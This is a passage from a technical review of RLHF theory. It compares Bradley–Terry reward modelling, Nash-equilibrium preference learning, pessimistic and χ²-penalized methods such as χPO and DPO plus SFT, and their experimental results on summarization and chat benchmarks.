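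The drawback is that the method ignores how often each response wins. If a response wins 99 of 100 comparisons against another, the single loss imposes a constraint as strong as the 99 wins. Together, these constraints require only that the two rewards differ by at most ε_r, so they don't determine which response is better. With X and Y, the program would not draw a wrong conclusion from the comparisons, but it would learn nothing from them.

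Kim, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no optimality guarantee like that of pessimistic maximum likelihood. They instead guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a reward function in the set violates the constraint on a new pair from the same source with probability at most √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), which is about 1% for 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.1. The proof has a gap, because it applies an inequality that holds for a fixed reward function to a reward function chosen using the data. If every prompt appears once and every response has its own reward, a reward function can satisfy all 10,000 constraints and still get half of the new pairs wrong.

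In their simulation, with ten states and two actions, the linear program's error fell faster than pessimistic maximum likelihood's as data accumulated. The simulated labeller always chose the better option. This is the best case for the constraints, and it violates the Bradley–Terry model.

### What pessimism can and cannot do about a false model

Pessimism helps indirectly when the fitted reward is wrong mainly on rare responses, because it keeps the learned policy near the data. This keeps C^π̂, which multiplies the misfit, small. The protection weakens as labels accumulate and the widths shrink. In the earlier example, the learner avoided the fluent false answer at 10,000 labels but chose it at ten million.

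With X and Y, where both responses have plenty of labels, pessimism does not change the final choice, but it can give false assurance. Pessimistic methods that use the reference policy as their baseline come with a guarantee that, with high probability, the learned policy is no worse than the reference. But if the reference gives Y 90% of the time, the learner switches to X once it has enough labels, and average utility falls by 2.5 units. The theorem's failure probability δ does not cover this loss, because δ accounts only for unlucky samples.

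### The case for keeping the model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley–Terry formulas "a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well in RLHF". Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if disagreement adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response. The noise can follow many distributions, including normal and uniform ones. The model goes wrong when disagreement differs from response to response, as it does when one group of raters cares far more than another.

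The loss with X and Y is also not specific to the Bradley–Terry model, since any method that uses only the 53% win rate faces the same ambiguity. Average utility is not always the right goal either. A method that gave full weight to intense preferences would favour small groups with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider potentially dangerous.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, argue against the Bradley–Terry model partly because fitted reward models predict only about 70% of human choices. This is weak evidence, because if people did follow Bradley–Terry and typical reward gaps were about 0.85, even a perfect reward model would predict only about 70% of their choices, and the rest would be noise.

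Ye and colleagues' direct comparison is more informative. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a model that judges pairs of responses directly, using the same starting model and preference data for both. With an 8-billion-parameter starting model, the two scored within two percentage points of each other on chat and safety, but on reasoning the pairwise model was right 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. They tuned the training settings mainly for the reward model, so the comparison may understate the pairwise model's advantage. However, the gain on reasoning does not show that a single reward cannot represent people's preferences there, because a model that reads two solutions side by side may find the step where they differ more easily.

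## Preferences without a reward: equilibrium policies

In the cycle from the previous section, labellers prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.6. No reward function fits these preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the log-odds of each preference equal to the reward gap between the two responses. Reward gaps around a cycle add up to zero, but these log-odds are 0.41 each and add up to 1.22, so the errors of any fit must also add up to 1.22.

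A model that always gives the same response does badly here because some other response beats it 60% of the time, but a model that randomizes among responses can avoid this.

### The policy that no other policy beats

Let P(a ≻ b) be a general preference model, which gives the probability that a beats b without requiring a reward. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a response from policy π beats an independent response from π′. A Nash policy π* satisfies

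P(π* ≻ π′) ≥ ½ for every policy π′.

The name comes from game theory. Two players each choose a policy, and the first wins with probability P(π ≻ π′). If both play π*, neither gains by switching. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) also calls this policy the minimax winner or von Neumann winner, and cites 1960s work on voting for the idea.

For the cycle, let p_A, p_B and p_C be the policy's probabilities. Its win rates against opponents that always give one response are

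- against A: 0.5 + 0.1·(p_C − p_B)
- against B: 0.5 + 0.1·(p_A − p_C)
- against C: 0.5 + 0.1·(p_B − p_A).

All three are at least 0.5 only if the probabilities are equal, so the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. If people preferred A to B 90% of the time and the other two preferences stayed at 60%, the Nash policy would give C two thirds of the time and A and B a sixth each. C gains because it beats A, which now beats B more often.

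A Nash policy always exists when there are finitely many responses and policies can randomize freely among them. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has a value, which must be ½ because both players have the same options. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, always giving the response with the highest reward is a Nash policy, so the definition extends the usual goal of maximizing reward. The definition does not recover how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters mildly prefer X and 40% strongly prefer Y, X wins 53% of comparisons and the Nash policy always gives X.

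Huang and colleagues score a policy by its duality gap, which in this game equals 4·(w − ½), where w is the strongest opponent's win rate against that policy. The policy that always answers A in the cycle has a duality gap of 0.4, and a Nash policy has a gap of 0.

### The equilibrium with a KL penalty

The regularized game charges each player for departing from the reference policy:

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π′‖π_ref).

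The learner maximizes J and the opponent minimizes it. Ye and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, at which both players use the same policy π*. Against a fixed opponent π*, the learner faces an ordinary KL-regularized problem in which the reward of a response is its win rate against π*. With η = 1/β, the equilibrium therefore satisfies

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(η·P(a ≻ π*)).

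The policy appears on both sides, so a learner has to search for a fixed point. The solutions below are for the cycle and a reference policy that favours A.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Equilibrium at β = 0.1 | 73% | 6% | 21% |
| Equilibrium at β = 0.01 | 35% | 26% | 39% |

C gains at first because it beats the common response A. As the penalty weakens further, the equilibrium approaches equal thirds.

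This equilibrium differs from the usual RLHF optimum even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, because the exponent contains a win probability instead of a reward. Ye and colleagues point out that using the log-odds of winning as the payoff would recover the standard problem, and say they kept the probability mostly for historical reasons.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, credit this approach, Nash learning from human feedback, to Munos and colleagues. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly moves the policy towards responses that beat a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, while keeping each new policy close to the last. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that computing this mixture exactly is intractable because there are exponentially many responses, and introduces INPO,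 which samples from the current policy instead. According to Nan and colleagues, most of this work assumes the preference function is known and studies how quickly the updates reach equilibrium. An offline learner must also estimate the preference function from a fixed set of comparisons.

### Pessimism about the preferences and the opponent

Ye and colleagues adapt the max-min method to this game. Their algorithm, pessimistic equilibrium learning from human feedback, has three steps:

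1. Fit a preference function P̂ by maximum likelihood from a class 𝒫 that contains the true one.
2. Keep every function in 𝒫 whose squared differences from P̂, summed over the n compared pairs, are at most log(|𝒫|/δ).
3. Return the policy π̂ with the highest worst-case value of J, where the worst case ranges over all opponents and all the functions that remain.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's worst value against any opponent is below the equilibrium value by at most

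4·√(2·log(|𝒫|/δ)·C/n).

This gap includes the KL penalties. The coefficient C measures how much the squared error in a preference function can grow when moving from the data to the target policy π* paired with an opponent, in the worst case over all opponents in the policy class.

The proof shows where the opponents come from. Let π̃ and P̃ be the opponent and preference function that are worst for π*. When the true function P is in the set, the worst-case value of π̂ is no higher than its true value against any opponent. Since π̂ has the highest worst case, that value is at least the worst case of π*. Finally, π* does at least as well against π̃ as against itself, because it is the equilibrium. The KL terms cancel, and the gap is at most

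P(π* ≻ π̃) − P̃(π* ≻ π̃).

In the reward setting, the corresponding error involved the comparator policy and a fixed baseline. Here it involves π* and an opponent selected by the minimization, which tends to pick opponents that the data covers poorly. The data must therefore cover π* paired with every opponent. Cui and Du introduced this condition, called unilateral coverage, for two-player games in 2022.

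The three-response example shows how much data the bound can require. Its reference policy answers A 89.9% of the time, B 10% and C 0.1%. Suppose the target always answers B, and comparing one pair of responses reveals nothing about any other pair. An opponent that always answers A contributes a coefficient of about 6, because A meets B in 18% of comparisons. An opponent that always answers C contributes 5,000, because B meets C once in 5,000 comparisons. With log(|𝒫|/δ) = 10 and a target gap of 0.05, the bound requires about 710,000 comparisons for the first opponent alone and 640 million for both. Ye and colleagues expect the coefficient to become very large for language models.

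### Why covering the equilibrium policy is not enough

Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences, even if the learner knows that the true preference function is one of two. Their example has one prompt and four responses, a, b, c and d, and the reference policy never produces d. In one version, it produces each of the other three a third of the time. People are indifferent among a, b and c, so each label is equally likely to favor either response. The two candidate preference functions differ only in how often each response beats d.

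| Response | Share of the data | Wins against d in world 1 | Wins against d in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | 50% | 0% |
| b | 1/3 | 0% | 50% |
| c | 1/3 | 100% | 0% |

Always answering *a* is a Nash policy in world 1, and always answering *b* is one in world 2. The largest density ratio is only 3 for each policy, so the data covers both well. But the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner must choose a policy without knowing which world it is in.

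Suppose the learner gives the four responses with probabilities p_a, p_b, p_c and p_d. In world 1, an opponent that always answers d gains from b and loses to c, while an opponent that always answers c beats d. The duality gap is at least

2·max(p_b − p_c, p_d) ≥ p_b − p_c + p_d = 1 − p_a − 2p_c.

In world 2, d beats both a and c, so the duality gap is 2p_a + 2p_c. The gaps in the two worlds add up to at least 1 + p_a, so one of them is at least ½ however many comparisons the learner has. The best hedge gives b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each, and in either world an opponent can beat it 62.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues state a smaller lower bound of 1/8 on the expected duality gap.

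In the reward setting, an unseen response could be excellent without harming the guarantee, because the guarantee compared the learner only with covered policies. Here a response is good only if it does well against every alternative, and the labels on a don't show how it would do against d. The Bradley–Terry model would rule out both worlds, because three responses that tie with one another have equal rewards and so would have the same win rate against d.

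### Self-play with a χ² penalty

Huang and colleagues also give a positive result under a condition weaker than unilateral coverage. Their algorithm, iterative χPO, uses the comparisons once, to fit a preference function by least squares. The policy then improves by playing against itself:

1. Start from the reference policy.
2. In each round, draw a response from the current policy for each prompt, and score every other response by how strongly the fitted function prefers it to that one.
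3. Update the policy to raise this score, with the mixed χ² and KL penalty of χPO and a further penalty for moving far from the previous round's policy.
4. Return a policy that picks one of the rounds at random and answers as that round's policy would.

As in χPO, the mixed penalty limits the density ratios. Each update is a regression on m pairs of responses from the reference policy, and these pairs need no labels.

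Leaving out logarithms, the duality gap is at most of order

s(C) + C·(V/√m + 1/√n)

for the best choice of C ≥ 1, where V limits the size of the implicit rewards. The term s(C) compares two opponents of the learned policy: the strongest one overall, and the strongest one whose χ² divergence from the reference policy is at most C on every prompt. It is small if some nearly optimal opponent stays close to the data. This is the local coverage condition.

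Local coverage differs from unilateral coverage if we add to the cycle a response D that loses every comparison and has a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰, with A, B and C sharing the rest equally. Unilateral coverage fails badly because it includes the pairing of the Nash policy with an opponent that always answers D. Local coverage holds with the constant C at about 1, because D is never a good reply and always answering A, B or C has a χ² divergence of about 1. In the four-response example, by contrast, the strongest opponent may always answer d, which the reference policy never gives. No finite constant C admits that opponent, so s(C) does not shrink.

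Each step is ordinary supervised learning, so the algorithm avoids the confidence set and max-min search that Ye and colleagues' method needs. However, it requires many rounds, and the policy class must contain the solution to each round's problem. When unlabelled pairs are plentiful, the theorem sets the number of rounds close to the number of comparisons, so 10,000 comparisons would require nearly 10,000 policy updates.

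### Limiting the opponent to what the data supports

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, find that pessimism over all opponents can push the learner towards responses outside the data. In their example, which has no KL penalty, y₁ always beats y₂, and labellers never compared either with y₃. The set of plausible preference functions therefore allows any win rate against y₃.

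If the learner always answers y₁, an opponent that answers y₃ might win every time, so the worst-case win rate is 0. If the learner instead gives y₁ and y₃ half the time each, its worst-case win rate is 0.25, counting two identical responses as half a win. No other policy has a higher worst-case win rate, so the pessimistic learner chooses this one, even though it has no evidence that y₃ is any good.

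More unseen responses make this worse. With 99 of them, the learner would give y₁ and each unseen response 1% of the time, so 99% of its answers would lie outside the data. Pessimism about rewards instead gives unseen responses low scores, so the learner avoids them. A KL penalty reduces the problem if the reference policy rarely gives the unseen responses, because the penalty then discourages both players from using them.

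Gupta and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the opponent to a covered set of policies. For any pair of policies in this set and any two plausible preference functions, the mean squared difference between the functions under that pair is at most C times its value on the data. The set includes every policy whose density ratios to the data source are at most √C. The learner then maximizes its worst-case value over the plausible functions and the opponents in this set. In the example, the opponent can use only y₁ and y₂, and the learner always answers y₁.

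Without a KL penalty, the reasoning behind the guarantee is short. Some covered policy wins at least half the time against every covered opponent under the true preferences. Under any other plausible function, its win rate is lower by at most the root-mean-square difference between the functions, which is at most √C times the difference on the data. The learner's worst case is at least as high as this policy's, and the true function is in the set. Gupta and colleagues state the result as

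P(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ ½ − 2√(C·ε) for every covered policy π,

where ε bounds the average absolute difference between plausible functions on the data. This form can be loose. If the functions differ by 0.01 on every pair and C is 100, it guarantees nothing, whereas the mean squared difference is 0.0001 and the argument above guarantees a win rate of 40%.

The restricted guarantee does not contradict Huang and colleagues' impossibility result, because it applies only to opponents in the covered set. In the four-response example, always answering b wins exactly half the time against any mixture of a, b and c, which satisfies the guarantee. In world 1 the same policy loses every comparison with d. This matters if the developer wants a policy that no alternative beats, but not if it is enough that none of the alternatives people have judged beats it.

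Computing the restricted solution is also difficult. Without pessimism, the game is symmetric and one policy can train against itself. Pessimism breaks the symmetry because the preference function is chosen to be worst for the learner, never for the opponent. Gupta and colleagues' practical algorithm, P3O (pessimistic preference-based policy optimization), replaces the objective with a variational bound, which leaves a game between a policy and a preference model. Alternating gradient steps train the policy to win under the current preference model and adjust the preference model against the policy's current choices. PRPO is a simpler version for the Bradley–Terry model, with a reward model in place of the preference model. The guarantee applies to the exact solution of the restricted game, which neither algorithm computes.

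### Why a greedy learner can still succeed

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a guarantee for general preferences with no pessimism at all. The learner fits a preference function by maximum likelihood and returns its KL-regularized equilibrium. With probability at least 1 − δ, the penalized gap is at most g once

n ≥ 8η·(e^(2η) + 4η²·e^(8η))·C·log(𝓝/δ)/g,

where 𝓝 is the number of candidate functions and C is the coefficient from the same paper's Bradley–Terry theorem, which is 1 when the data matches the reference policy. Ye and colleagues' gap shrinks like 1/√n, whereas this one shrinks like 1/n.

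The factor e^(8η) makes the sample requirement large. At η = 1, with log(𝓝/δ) = 10 and g = 0.05, the theorem requires about 19 million comparisons, compared with 24,000 for the same paper's Bradley–Terry theorem. At η = 2 it requires about 450 billion. A small η, however, leaves little room to improve on the reference policy, whose penalized gap is already at most η/8, or 0.125 at η = 1.

This result is consistent with the impossibility proof, even though the theorem does not assume coverage of the equilibrium policy or its opponents. The KL penalty provides that coverage, as it does under the Bradley–Terry model, by keeping the density ratios of the equilibrium and of every best reply below e^η. It also limits both players to responses that the reference policy can produce, which excludes d.

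Suppose instead that the reference policy gives d one time in a million and shares the rest equally among a, b and c. In world 2, d beats this policy about five times in six. But with η = 10, the best penalized opponent gives d only about 28 times in a million, because the penalty outweighs the gain. So the reference policy's penalized gap is only about 0.000002, while its duality gap without the penalty is about 1.3. The penalized gap stays small until η approaches 41, where the best penalized opponent gives d half the time and e^(8η) is far larger than any dataset.

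The exponential factor is a real limitation of learners that rely on the penalty for exploration, not just an artefact of the proof. Nan and colleagues study INPO when it collects new labels on its own responses in every round. They construct a problem where its gap stays above a constant, with probability at least 1 − δ, until the number of comparisons reaches about δ·e^(1/(4β))/4. At δ = 0.1, that is 1.8 billion comparisons for β = 0.01, but less than one for β = 0.1, where the bound is uninformative. Their own method removes the exponential dependence by also sampling from opponents chosen to expose poorly covered parts of the game, which requires new labels on those opponents' responses.

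## How practical algorithms depart from the theorems, and what experiments show

The guarantees for greedy and pessimistic learners depend on conditions that language-model training rarely meets.

| What the theorems assume | What developers do |
|---|---|
| The responses come from π_ref, or from a source with known probabilities | Use public datasets with responses from many models |
| Rewards lie in a known, narrow range | Train reward models and DPO policies whose scores have no built-in limit |
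| The class contains the true reward or the regularized optimum | Pick an architecture, with no way to check |
| The class is linear, or finite and of moderate size | Train networks with billions of weights |
| The learner finds the exact optimum | Run gradient descent for one or a few passes over the data |
| The learner can compute a confidence width | Use density ratios, an imitation loss or an ensemble in its place |
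| The learner sets β from the comparator's coverage | Copy β from earlier work or tune it on held-out results |

### Labels on another model's responses

χPO uses the density ratio π/π_ref to measure how rare a response is in the data, which makes sense only if π_ref produced the data. Huang and colleagues' experiment does not meet this condition, because the comparisons come from a summarization dataset published in 2020 and the reference policy is a version of Pythia, a family of open language models released in 2023.

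This mismatch matters when the reference policy often gives a kind of response that no labeller judged. If it does so 5% of the time, a policy that always gives that kind of response has a χ² divergence of 9.5 and a KL divergence of 3, so at β = 0.005 the combined penalty is only about 0.06. A modest overestimate of the response's reward is enough to outweigh that penalty, and the labels contain nothing to correct it.

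The theorem that Liu and colleagues prove for DPO plus SFT is more flexible, because it measures coverage against whatever source produced the pairs.

### Reward range and optimization error

The χPO theorem also requires a limit V on differences in implicit reward. Huang and colleagues write that developers can measure and control V, for example by clipping. However, they note in their appendix that enforcing the limit on a policy class would mean checking every pair of responses under every policy. They also note that clipping the implicit reward of a single response can exclude the optimal policy, because that reward matches the true one only up to an unknown constant for each prompt.

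They therefore also analyze a version with a separate reward model, whose scores are easy to clip. Its penalty replaces the ratio π/π_ref with π/(π_ref + s·π), which cannot exceed 1/s. Without the smoothing constant s, a few prompts with very large ratios could dominate the penalty, and the guarantee would depend on the largest density ratio in the policy class. The theorem allows s up to β/(8R), where R is the largest reward. With β = 0.005 and R = 1, the largest allowed s caps the ratio at 1,600. The bound has a separate term for optimization error, so the learner need not find the exact optimum. Another term shrinks as the number of unlabelled prompts grows, and these are easy to collect.

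### What the formulas prescribe for a real network

Both theorems give formulas for their tuning parameters. When the comparator's coverage is unknown, β in χPO should be proportional to V·e^(2R)·√(L/n), where L = log(|Π|/δ) measures the size of the policy class. For DPO plus SFT, the weight α on pessimism should be √(24·L/n)/(1 + e^R)², where L now measures the size of the reward class. The table uses R = 1, V = 2 and the dataset sizes from the two papers, and sets χPO's unspecified constant to 1.

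| | β for χPO (1 billion weights, 92,900 comparisons) | α for DPO plus SFT (7 billion weights, 60,000 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with L = 10 | 0.15 | 0.0046 |
| Formula with L from counting 16-bit weights | about 5,000 | about 400 |
| Values in the experiments | 0.05 and 0.005 | 0.005 |

At β = 5,000, χPO would return the reference policy almost unchanged. At α = 400, DPO plus SFT would imitate the preferred responses and give the comparisons almost no weight. Liu and colleagues' α is close to the formula's value for L = 10, but probably by coincidence, since they selected it on held-out data and nothing connects a 7-billion-parameter network with L = 10.

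Realizability also depends on β, because a developer who changes β also changes which policy the network must be able to represent.

### Why the best β is hard to find

For a single comparator policy π, the best χ² penalty strength is β = Δ/(2√D(π)), where Δ is the root-mean-square error in reward differences and D(π) is the χ² divergence of π from the reference policy. The best β is therefore larger for comparators closer to the reference. The single β that would suit all comparators depends on how coverage and true reward vary across policies, and Huang and colleagues write in a footnote that it is "unclear how to select" it from data. A developer can estimate coverage by sampling, but the true reward is unknown.

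If the learner has a separate reward model and knows Δ, however, it can do without the true reward. Let Â(π) be the estimated advantage of π over the reference policy. By the earlier inequality, the error in Â(π) is at most Δ·√D(π), so

Â(π) − Δ·√D(π)

is a lower bound on the true advantage. The policy with the highest lower bound is at most 2Δ·√D(π) worse than any comparator π, by the usual argument for lower confidence bounds. This policy also solves the χ²-penalized problem for one particular β, namely Δ/(2√D) with D taken at the policy itself. The learner can therefore train at several values of β, estimate Â and D for each resulting policy by sampling, and keep the policy with the highest bound.

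In the three-response example, Δ is about 0.02 and the rule works well.

| β | Estimated advantage | √D | Lower bound | True loss against always answering B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.073 | 0.85 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| 0.005 | 0.181 | 2.12 | 0.138 | 0.01 |
| 0.0005 | 0.185 | 3.07 | 0.124 | 0.04 |

The rule selects β = 0.005, which has the smallest true loss, but it needs Δ. If the learner assumed Δ = 0.2 instead of 0.02, it would keep the reference policy, and if it assumed 0.002, it would choose β = 0.0005. For a neural reward model, the theoretical bound on Δ is far too large to use. Choosing β therefore involves the same difficulty as computing a confidence width. Ye and colleagues note that the uncertainty of a general neural network has no closed form and that practitioners use heuristics.

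In practice, developers tune β or related settings on held-out results. When a judge compares samples from the trained policies, this tuning uses new judgements of the policies' own responses, which the offline theory assumes are unavailable. Selecting among a few policies takes far fewer judgements than learning one. With 1,000 judgements for each of five candidates, all five estimated win rates are within 5 percentage points of the true rates with probability at least 90%.

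The β in a paper's code may also differ from the β in its theorem. Ye and colleagues found that IPO, which fits log-ratios with a squared loss, did not normally converge until they divided each response's log-probability by its length. With that division and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the target difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses is 5 nats per token. For two 200-token responses this is 1,000 nats in total, the same target that a coefficient of 0.0005 gives without the division.

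### Density ratios in real training runs

According to Ye and colleagues, the average ratio π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) between the trained and initial policies exceeded exp(25), or about 72 billion, in RLHF training runs that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022. Ye and colleagues do not explain how they took the average. If the figure comes from a KL divergence of 25 nats, the average ratio C^π is at least exp(25), because log C^π is never smaller than the KL divergence. The text need not change dramatically to produce such a ratio, since over 200 tokens an average increase of about 13% in the probability of each token is enough.

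Ye and colleagues also estimated the KL divergence between two of Google's open models, using the 7-billion-parameter Gemma to collect data for aligning the 2-billion-parameter version. It averaged 456.4 nats over 15,000 prompts. This case is more extreme because neither model started as a copy of the other, but it is relevant to developers who train on responses from someone else's model.

The next table shows the effect on a bound of order √(C^π/n), with all constants and the class size left out.

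| Comparator | Average density ratio | Bound with 100,000 comparisons | Comparisons for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 from the reference policy | about 8 | 0.01 | 3,300 |
| Policy with an average ratio of exp(25) | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 850 | 29 trillion |
| Policy with a KL divergence of 456.4 nats | at least 10¹⁹⁸ | about 10⁹⁷ | about 10²⁰¹ |

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, any bound above 1 is uninformative. Ye and colleagues conclude that a fixed dataset is unlikely to yield the optimal policy and that developers should collect new labels during training.

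Their conclusion is sound for an optimal policy far from the reference policy, but the exp(25) figure describes the policy that training produced and does not show which comparators are worth matching. A pessimistic learner's guarantee, unlike a greedy learner's, still applies to closer comparators such as best-of-16, whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats. The density ratios alone do not show how much reward a developer gives up by matching a closer comparator instead of the optimal policy.

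### How a method can help when its bound is empty

The error bound allows for the worst arrangement of reward errors, so at an average ratio of exp(25) it permits an error about 270,000 times the root-mean-square error on the data. If a reward model applies what it learned about accuracy or tone to new text, its errors there may be only a few times larger than on the data.

The algorithm also never computes the bound. With a χ² penalty, the remaining overestimate depends on the actual error Δ, even if the provable limit on Δ is extremely large. A β that suits the actual error can therefore limit overoptimization even when the theorem's β would prevent any learning.

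A successful experiment does not confirm the theorem, because any method that keeps the policy nearer to the reference may avoid a collapse, and so may stopping earlier. An experiment provides stronger evidence if it varies a quantity in the theorem and the results change as predicted.

### χPO on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, which already had supervised training on the task. Both used about 92,900 comparisons, with the same learning rate and other general settings. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged how often each final model's summaries beat a baseline. The figures are averages over three random seeds, with standard errors.

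| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

At β = 0.05 with one pass, which the researchers call a standard setup for DPO, DPO and χPO differ by 0.7 points with a standard error of about 2.5, so they are tied. This is also the best setting in the table for each method. But χPO does much less damage than DPO when the developer chooses a poor setting. At β = 0.005, DPO ends up losing almost every comparison, while χPO's win rate stays slightly above 50%.

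The experiment varied β, and the result has the direction the theory predicts. DPO's failure in the earlier four-response problem requires β to be at most 1/(2·log n), which is 0.044 for this dataset. In the experiment, DPO collapsed at β = 0.005 and was competitive at β = 0.05. The match is only rough, because the threshold assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and DPO's implicit rewards may have had a wider range.

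The comparison at equal β favours χPO in one respect, because its objective adds a χ² penalty to a full KL penalty of the same strength and so always regularizes more. Accordingly, χPO had a much lower KL divergence from the reference at the same β, measured over two of the seeds. A fairer test would also give DPO stronger penalties. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarization, ten times the larger value in the table. Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ by only a factor of ten.

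The theorem assumes that the learner maximizes the likelihood exactly, so it does not account for the number of passes over the data. More passes bring the learner closer to that maximum, yet χPO's win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8 points between two and four passes, nearly five times the standard error of the difference. Pessimism evidently did not remove the need to stop training early. The cause could be the network fitting noise in the labels or the mismatch between the dataset and the reference policy, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

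Huang and colleagues came close to measuring overoptimization directly by recording the win rate every 250 steps over two passes through the training data. DPO peaked after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO improved smoothly and levelled off. They did not report whether the learned reward kept rising, which the definition of overoptimization also requires. The win rates came from GPT-4o's judgments of the summaries, so they may not match human preferences.

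### DPO plus SFT on chat

Liu and colleagues trained two sets of chat models with about 7 billion parameters. The first set started from a version of Mistral, an open model, fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, and used comparisons from UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The second set started from a fine-tuned version of Gemma and used about 7,000 comparisons from several public datasets. The baseline was DPO with the same β, batch size and learning rate. The configuration lists a single random seed.

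They infer overoptimization from the training log. During DPO training, the log-probability of the preferred responses falls sharply, and it falls much less when the imitation loss is added. This is weak evidence that the imitation loss reduces overoptimization, because that loss directly raises the log-probability whether or not the model's answers improve.

The other evidence concerns final quality. GPT-4 compared answers to 200 held-out prompts, and Liu and colleagues discarded a quarter of its judgements as unusable.

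| Measure | DPO plus SFT, Mistral | DPO, Mistral | DPO plus SFT, Gemma | DPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model | 79.0% | 77.3% | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| Head-to-head win rate | 56.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 21.0% | 17.3% | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 23.3% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

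MT-Bench has 160 questions in eight areas, and GPT-4 scores the answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, and a version of GPT-4 judges whether a model's answer beats GPT-4's own.

DPO plus SFT is ahead in every row, but often only slightly. With 150 judgements, the standard error of a head-to-head win rate is about 4 points, so neither 56% nor 54% clearly differs from 50%. On AlpacaEval, the gain with Mistral shrinks from 3.7 to 2.1 points after the adjustment for length, so longer answers may explain part of the gain. With Gemma, the difference is less than 0.2 points with or without the adjustment. Liu and colleagues also report gains on mathematics, reasoning and coding benchmarks.

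The experiment used the same β, training length and amount of data within each set of models. It therefore shows that adding the imitation loss did no harm and probably helped a little, but it does not show that the gain is largest where coverage is poor, which the pessimistic explanation would predict.

Liu and colleagues did examine coverage of prompts. They extend their theorem to test prompts from a new distribution, where the bound on the gap grows with the largest density ratio between the test and training prompts. To check this ratio, they represented each prompt as 1,536 numbers using an OpenAI embedding model and plotted the prompts along the two directions in which the training prompts vary most. The benchmark prompts overlapped with the training prompts in this plot, but they could still be far apart in the other 1,534 directions. The plot also doesn't show how well the data covers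 the responses.

### Approximations in the other pessimistic methods

The theorems for PET, P3O and PRPO do not cover the policies these methods train in practice, and PEPO's theorem requires far more policies than the two or three used in its experiments. PEPO's proof shows only that the chance of all the policies overestimating the same response is at most 42% with three policies and 56% with two. Small ensembles can still work if the policies disagree strongly on poorly covered responses, but the proof gives little assurance that they will.

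### New labels compared with a fixed dataset

Ye and colleagues prove a guarantee for a pessimistic offline algorithm, but their main experiments test its online counterpart. They started from the same kind of fine-tuned Mistral model that Liu and colleagues used and took 60,000 training prompts from UltraFeedback. An 8-billion-parameter preference model built on Llama 3 replaced the human labeller. For the offline baselines, they sampled two responses per prompt and trained with DPO or IPO on the resulting labels.

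In each of three rounds, the online learner sampled four responses per prompt, used the labeller to pick the best in a small tournament, refitted its own preference model to all the data and trained again from the starting model. On 3,000 held-out prompts, the labeller preferred the online model's answers to those of offline IPO 78% of the time. The labeller had also provided the training signal, so this figure measures how well the model satisfied that labeller. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as an outside judge, the online model won 17.7% of comparisons and offline IPO won 9.4%. The online learner also used more labels, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from labelling the policy's own responses and how much came from having more labels.

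The AlpacaEval results also show how much the baselines vary. Liu and colleagues and Ye and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as judge and opponent, and their starting models scored nearly the same.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Liu and colleagues | Supervised only | 4.7% |
| Starting model, Ye and colleagues | Supervised only | 4.6% |
| Released Zephyr model | DPO | 11.0% |
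| Liu and colleagues | DPO, β = 0.01 | 17.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | DPO plus SFT, β = 0.01 | 21.0% |
| Ye and colleagues | DPO, β = 0.1 | 9.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | Online IPO, three rounds | 17.7% |

DPO's score ranges from 9.3% to 17.3% depending on who ran it. The labels and the penalty strength both differed, so the cause is unclear. This 8-point spread is about twice the gain that Liu and colleagues report from pessimism. Their offline DPO model also scored about as well as Ye and colleagues' online model. The teams that proposed the methods ran these comparisons themselves, so the strength of each baseline depends on their choices.

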